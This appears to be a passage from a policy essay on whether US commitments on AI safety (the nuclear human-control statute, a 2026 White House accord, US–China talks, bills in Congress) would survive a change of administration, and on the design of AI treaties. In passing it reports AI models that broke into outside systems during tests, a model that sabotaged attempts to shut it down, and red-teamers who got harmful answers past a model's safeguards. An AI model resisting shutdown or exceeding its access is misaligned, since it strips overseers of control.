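Congress put a version of the principle into law five weeks later. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had already been working on the act for months, so the Lima meeting probably did not cause the provision.

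Section 1638 is weaker than the laws protecting NATO membership or limiting HFCs because it states a policy but does not forbid spending or set a penalty. A 2023 bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Still, a new president cannot revoke section 1638 by executive order, and it remained law when Trump took office four weeks after Biden signed it.

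### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Trump administration first removed Biden's requirements, but by late 2026 it was collecting its own promises from companies. In the preceding months, AI developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines more capable than people, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

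The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. All but SpaceX had also made the promises to Biden. Amazon and Microsoft signed in July 2023 but are not among the six.

The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The 2023 commitments also called for outside testing but did not require this structure of auditors and board oversight.

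The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The pledge also had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published dates agreed between the companies and its task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire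 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which gives the accord some institutional support. But because a president created the task force, a later president could disband it.

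Some companies had made other promises earlier in September, before the accord. Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. According to Lau and colleagues, four paying customers then proposed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever its merits, the case points to a risk in relying on promises between competitors that no statute authorizes.

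### Talks with China

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office. Trump revived the idea after a summit with Xi in September 2026. The United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios, and both are political commitments.

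The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen, China, in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

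Bessent's version is much broader than the promise in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It could apply to drones, air defenses and target selection, where armed forces have stronger reasons to let machines act quickly. It is also less secure, because the governments published no shared wording to consult if they later disagree about what "involved" means.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give domestic AI rules a firmer basis, but by early December it had passed none of the three main proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

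| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

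Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with support from both parties, and Trahan was among its sponsors. One aim was to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It also added the risk that AI might improve itself without human help, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. A similar dispute over state rules held up the AIM Act until its sponsors found a compromise.

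The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the renamed safety institute, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy stressed outside checks on companies and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

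The bill's sponsors released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

Like the NATO Shield Act, any AI bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing legislation on independent testing and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Trump could veto it. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. But Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that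 escape control (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

None of the bills would be a promise to another country, but one could become the domestic law that implements a later agreement. The AIM Act did this for the Kigali Amendment, which the United States ratified after Congress passed the act.

### Pledges by form

| Pledge | Form | Position in December 2026 |
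|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, 2023 | Voluntary company promises | Survived 2025 formally |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Executive order | Revoked in 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | Survived 2025, with little effect |
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Government office without its own statute | Survived 2025 with a new name and purpose |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Not renounced |
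| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Policy statement in a statute | Still law |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary company promises | No turnover yet |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Political commitment | No turnover yet |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Reported oral understanding | No turnover yet |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts | Proposed statutes | Not law |

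Surviving one change of administration is weak evidence that a pledge will last, and the same is true of the Kigali Amendment. The pledges that survived in 2025 also required little of the new administration or, in the institute's case, could serve the administration's aims. By contrast, Biden's order had imposed reporting duties on companies, and the winning party had campaigned against it.

The pledges of 2026 will probably not face a change of party in the White House before January 20, 2029. The first evidence of whether the accord is working will come sooner, when the companies' deadlines arrive at the end of December and January.

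## Which of these features an AI pledge could have

The United States has not yet made another country a promise about AI that would require it to make a large sacrifice. A stronger promise could be one of three kinds. A *restraint pledge* would commit the United States to limiting its own most capable systems, for example by forbidding companies to train a model beyond a certain level until they had shown it was safe. A *nonproliferation pledge* would commit it to keeping dangerous systems, and the chips and model weights behind them, from spreading to other countries or to criminals. An *assistance pledge* would commit it to protecting other countries from attacks that use AI or to sharing the technology's benefits, such as computing power.

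A restraint pledge would require the United States to give up the most, because it leads in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates the US lead over China at about seven months, so a limit would stop American companies first. A nonproliferation pledge would reduce chip makers' foreign sales somewhat and could keep developers from publishing their models' weights. But the United States would keep its own systems, as it keeps its nuclear weapons under the Nonproliferation Treaty. An assistance pledge would require payments every year, so a government could stop paying without leaving the agreement, as the United States has done with the Multilateral Fund.

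One agreement could contain all three. Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, countries would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable models), share its benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join.

### Support in both parties

Americans of both parties are worried about AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

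Voters seem to prefer rules to a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters polled in June chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21. The institute favors regulation, and it told respondents that the standards would address bioweapons and loss of human control, which probably raised support. But 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats also supported regulating AI in a March poll by Vanderbilt University, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

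Support for slowing AI development is weaker when a question mentions falling behind other countries. In a September Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that might let other countries take the lead. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Trump has opposed a slowdown for the same reason, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

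A nonproliferation pledge fits these opinions best, because it offers some safety without giving up the US lead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. Republicans might also accept restraint if inspectors could check other countries. In an earlier survey reported by The Fulcrum, 71 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats favored an international agency with power to inspect large-scale AI. There is less evidence about assistance, though Democrats in the institute's poll supported international coordination more than Republicans did.

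Public concern has so far produced few committed supporters among elected Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Democrats disagree about how far to go. Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet department for AI (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He has also urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi, as Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

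Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A president could therefore still seek support in both parties before opinion divides along party lines, as it did over the Iran deal.

### Companies that would gain

DuPont came to support a ban on its own product because it could sell customers a more expensive substitute. An AI pledge would also create business for some companies. Auditors would gain if developers had to hire them, and security firms would gain if developers had to protect their model weights. Chip makers could sell new chips that report how customers use them.

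Auditors and security firms have much less political influence than the developers a restraint pledge would limit. If the six companies in the White House accord each paid auditors $50 million a year, the total would be $300 million, far less than one large data center costs.

The leading developers are a closer match for DuPont, since they would face the limits and might also sell the approved product. They could afford testing and security that smaller rivals could not. A nonproliferation pledge could also protect them from cheaper foreign competitors. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its best-known model on the outputs of Western ones. The losers would include start-ups that build on free, downloadable models and, under tighter export controls, chip makers such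 as Nvidia. Chip makers would do better under an assistance pledge, because other countries would need their products.

Critics call this kind of gain *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Leading AI developers could use safety rules to keep out competitors. DuPont also expected little competition in CFC substitutes, but governments could measure whether CFC production had stopped. It is much harder to measure whether an AI safeguard works, so developers might win protection from rivals in return for weak standards. To reduce this risk, Congress could exempt small companies and have the regulator choose the auditors, but those changes would also give leading developers less reason to support the pledge.

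### A statute before a treaty

A restraint treaty with China would be hard to get through the Senate, where it would need 67 votes. Even a party with 55 senators would need 12 votes from the other party, and suspicion of China is strong in both, as the debate over the Kigali Amendment showed. A nonproliferation treaty would be easier to approve because it would mostly restrict other countries.

A vaguer treaty might be even easier to agree on. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that governments first agree on shared objectives and then add protocols on the most urgent issues. Governments did this for the ozone layer, adopting the Montreal Protocol within three years of its parent convention. They also started with a framework convention for the climate, but it had few defenders in 2026 because its obligations were light. An AI convention without an early, specific protocol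 could have the same weakness.

Congress could instead pass a statute first, as it did with the AIM Act. The law could require developers to report large training runs, test their models and install safeguards before going further. Passing the law first could make the later treaty vote easier, as with the Kigali Amendment.

The AIM Act is an imperfect model, because American companies expected to profit from replacing HFCs even if China moved more slowly. A law that limited only American AI could help Chinese developers catch up. Congress could delay the strictest limits until the president certified that China had accepted equivalent ones. But if the limits also lapsed when the agreement ended, a president could cancel both with one notice of withdrawal. Congress could prevent this by specifying that limits already in force would remain until it repealed them.

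### Inspectors and shared facilities

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a verification authority whose inspectors would check that countries were obeying limits on AI research. The authority could be a technical body with staff from some of the member countries. But a treaty organization can't gain access to private companies on its own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects for compliance with the chemical weapons ban, reported in March 2026 on how AI could make those weapons easier to design. But it can't compel a company in San Francisco to submit its safety tests for outside review, as Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out. Congress would have to require that access.

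A regulator with its own statute and budget would be harder for a new president to redirect than the AI Safety Institute was. A nonproliferation pledge could use the Commerce Department's existing export-control offices, but their rules can change quickly. In May 2025 the department rescinded the Biden administration's rule on worldwide exports of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect, according to Dodge and Hochberg. In June 2026 a letter from the department led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release.

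An assistance pledge could come closest to being embedded the way NATO is. Shared data centers in allied countries, or joint teams defending government networks, would employ people in each country whose work depended on the arrangement. These projects would take years to build, and NATO's joint command also came later than its treaty. A pledge signed in late 2027 would have little more than a year to become embedded before the presidency might change parties in January 2029.

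### What leaving would cost

Like the Montreal Protocol, an AI treaty could restrict trade with countries outside it. A ban on selling them advanced chips would deter most members from leaving, but not the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. Those companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments would hesitate to cut off a country they rely on for protection.

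Losing customers would be a more believable penalty. Members could allow only companies from member countries to sell advanced models in their markets. American developers would then lose those markets if the United States left, which would give them a strong reason to lobby the president to stay. The loss would grow as more countries joined.

Finke also discusses a much harsher arrangement, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Breaking the agreement would have severe consequences, but senators would have an obvious reason to vote against the treaty, since a foreign government could switch off American data centers.

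| Feature | Restraint | Nonproliferation | Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | High | Low to moderate | Moderate, every year |
| Bipartisan constituency | Possible, if China is bound too | Most likely | Uncertain |
| Domestic industry benefit | Auditors, security firms, perhaps leading developers | Leading developers, at chip makers' expense | Chip makers and data center builders |
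| Treaty form | Difficult | Possible | Possible, if cheap |
| Institutional embedding | Strong only with a statute and inspectors | Some already exists | Strong if countries share facilities |
| Penalty for leaving | Loss of markets, and rivals freed from limits | Other countries may spread the technology too | Mostly loss of trust |

### Comparisons with older treaties

Most published comparisons are with nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) presents nuclear governance as a ready template. Governments spread peaceful nuclear energy while controlling access to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and could similarly share the benefits of AI while keeping the most powerful systems from dangerous users. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose statement of purpose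 follows Article I of the Nonproliferation Treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

Critics reply that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for, but AI has no such line, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. Hatz accepts that the technologies differ but argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show which policies would fail.

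One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international agency. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

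Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that past arms control succeeded only between equals, while Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. Finke estimates that the United States is well short of that lead. Reaching it could make agreement harder, because China would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it in second place. The two countries might more easily agree to keep dangerous systems from everyone else.

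Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, also find that nonproliferation has the strongest precedent. They call their version "NPT+" because it would add rules about how countries use the technology. But they doubt it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons, and they leave open whether limits checked by inspections or an international monopoly would be better.

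Deterrence is another model. Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers refrain from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Like the nuclear umbrella, this would need no treaty, but each side would have to guess what the other would do.

The Montreal Protocol appears less often in this literature. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, lists it as a precedent alongside the Nonproliferation Treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The speaker warns that these treaties show only that countries have done somewhat similar things before.

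### Finding a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, but no other product yet does what the most capable AI models do.

A treaty could make safe versions of capable AI systems the substitute for unsafe ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes *if-then commitments*, under which a developer whose model has a particular dangerous capability must delay the model until specified protections are in place. The first company to develop those protections could sell a product that its competitors could not, giving it an incentive like DuPont's.

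This solution depends on safeguards that work and tests that can prove they do. Finke describes a 2025 study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. If tests remain this unreliable, regulators will either approve unsafe systems or refuse to approve any, which would turn the conditional limit into a ban.

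### Checking compliance

Dodge and Hochberg consider it almost impossible to verify an AI agreement with an adversary. They point out that the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, so an inspector has nothing to count.

Chips are easier to count. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than 50 years of nuclear monitoring. According to Hatz, Baker argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in time. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) mentions chips that would alert an international authority to unauthorized code. It also warns that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, allowed countries to cheat. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026)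 argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the most advanced AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues object that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This may be too pessimistic, since American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in 1988. But they went to count missiles, while AI inspectors might learn trade secrets or military plans. Counting chips would also do little for a nonproliferation pledge once a model's weights had leaked, because people could copy the weights and run them on ordinary commercial hardware or rented computers.

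### Keeping limits up to date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed computing limit weakens over time. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level every year, then after four years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a system that would originally have needed 81 times as many (3⁴ = 81).

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit any training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report, and would cover computing clusters with the power of as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The full draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. These rules would stay effective longer, but would require the United States to give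 up far more than most of the restrictions now before Congress.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a less drastic solution. The Senate could consent in advance to a procedure for tightening the limits, and a statute could require the American regulator to adopt each change. But the Protocol's members had years between major adjustments, while AI limits might need several changes a year. The Protocol's two-thirds vote on adjustments would also be hard to use in an agreement between the United States and China, since neither would let other countries outvote it on its own defense.

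Finke proposes to impose limits at once and give a new organization five years to work out when it would be safe to relax them. If the members could not agree on the organization's conditions by then, they could end the agreement or extend it for two years. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. The right to leave would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

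A five-year term and a four-month notice period suit a fast-moving technology, but they would make the pledge easier to end. A president who gave notice on January 20 could withdraw the United States by May 20, and every five-year term would include a presidential election.

### The temptation to cheat

The formula for nuclear deterrence also applies to cheating if the chance of detection replaces the chance of retaliation. If the gain from secretly breaking the limit is nine times the loss from being caught, inspectors must catch more than 90 percent of violations to deter cheating. Secretly building a much more capable AI system might give a country a military advantage, while smuggling CFCs could make it some money.

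Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat and the United States to comply, because American institutions enforce treaties at home. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two governments won't trust each other, but argues that restraint is still rational if each is confident enough that the other is constrained. Wagman therefore proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

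Early detection would also reduce the gain from cheating. An inspector who noticed a forbidden training run in its first week could report it before it produced a useful model. A government that fears it could not control the system also has less to gain from cheating. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in 2025 in which an OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, and call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of cutting-edge AI. They reject arms control as a way to do this, but a government that shares their concern about controlling such a system has less reason to build one secretly.

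### A US–China pledge worked through

Suppose that in late 2027 the United States and China promise not to train systems above an agreed capability without verified safeguards. They might set the limit at a system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help, which is similar to one of Finke's examples.

Developers can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do. The two governments would therefore require companies to report any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation, and to pause those runs regularly for tests. If a model came close to the limit, training would stop until inspectors had confirmed that the company could contain the model, protect its weights and shut it down. The governments could first raise disputes through the AI incident channel they announced in 2026.

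The pledge's prospects would depend heavily on its legal form. The table applies the features from the earlier cases to two versions of the pledge, a joint statement by the two presidents and a treaty that follows an American statute.

| Feature | Joint statement | Statute, then treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan constituency | Little | Some, since both votes would require it |
| Domestic industry benefit | Little | Some, mainly for auditors and security firms |
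| Treaty form | No | Yes |
| Institutional embedding | Little | Some at first, stronger after several years |
| Low cost | No | No |
| Penalty for leaving | Some, since China could resume training | Some, or strong if members restrict market access |

Now suppose that a president who opposes the pledge takes office on January 20, 2029, and that the treaty requires a year's notice.

| Time needed | Joint statement | Statute, then treaty |
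|---|---|---|
| A day | Renounce the promise and end inspections | Give notice, bar Chinese inspectors and tell the regulator to stop enforcing |
| About a year | Nothing left to undo | Complete the withdrawal and loosen the regulator's rules |
| Only with Congress | Nothing left to undo | Repeal the limit, the duty to report training runs and the regulator itself |

Barring the inspectors on the first day would violate the treaty during the notice period, but an American court would be unlikely to stop it. A company that trained beyond the limit, however, could face a fine from the next administration, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties. Congress could add to that risk by letting states or competitors sue.

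The regulator's rules would be easier to weaken than the HFC limits, which have held because Congress wrote them as percentages. A limit on AI capabilities would depend on tests that experts keep revising, so Congress would have to leave most of the details to the regulator, and a new president could appoint someone who would choose easier tests. To protect against this, Congress could add a cruder limit on computation that fell by a fixed share every year, and let the regulator tighten it but not relax it.

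No American law could keep China in the agreement. If the new president stopped inspections, China could do the same the next day, and American companies would then be under limits that their main foreign rivals might be ignoring. The American companies would have a strong case for repeal. Congress could prepare for this by writing into the law that the limits loosen only if inspectors or intelligence agencies find that China has broken its own limits. A president then couldn't loosen the American limits just by ending inspections.
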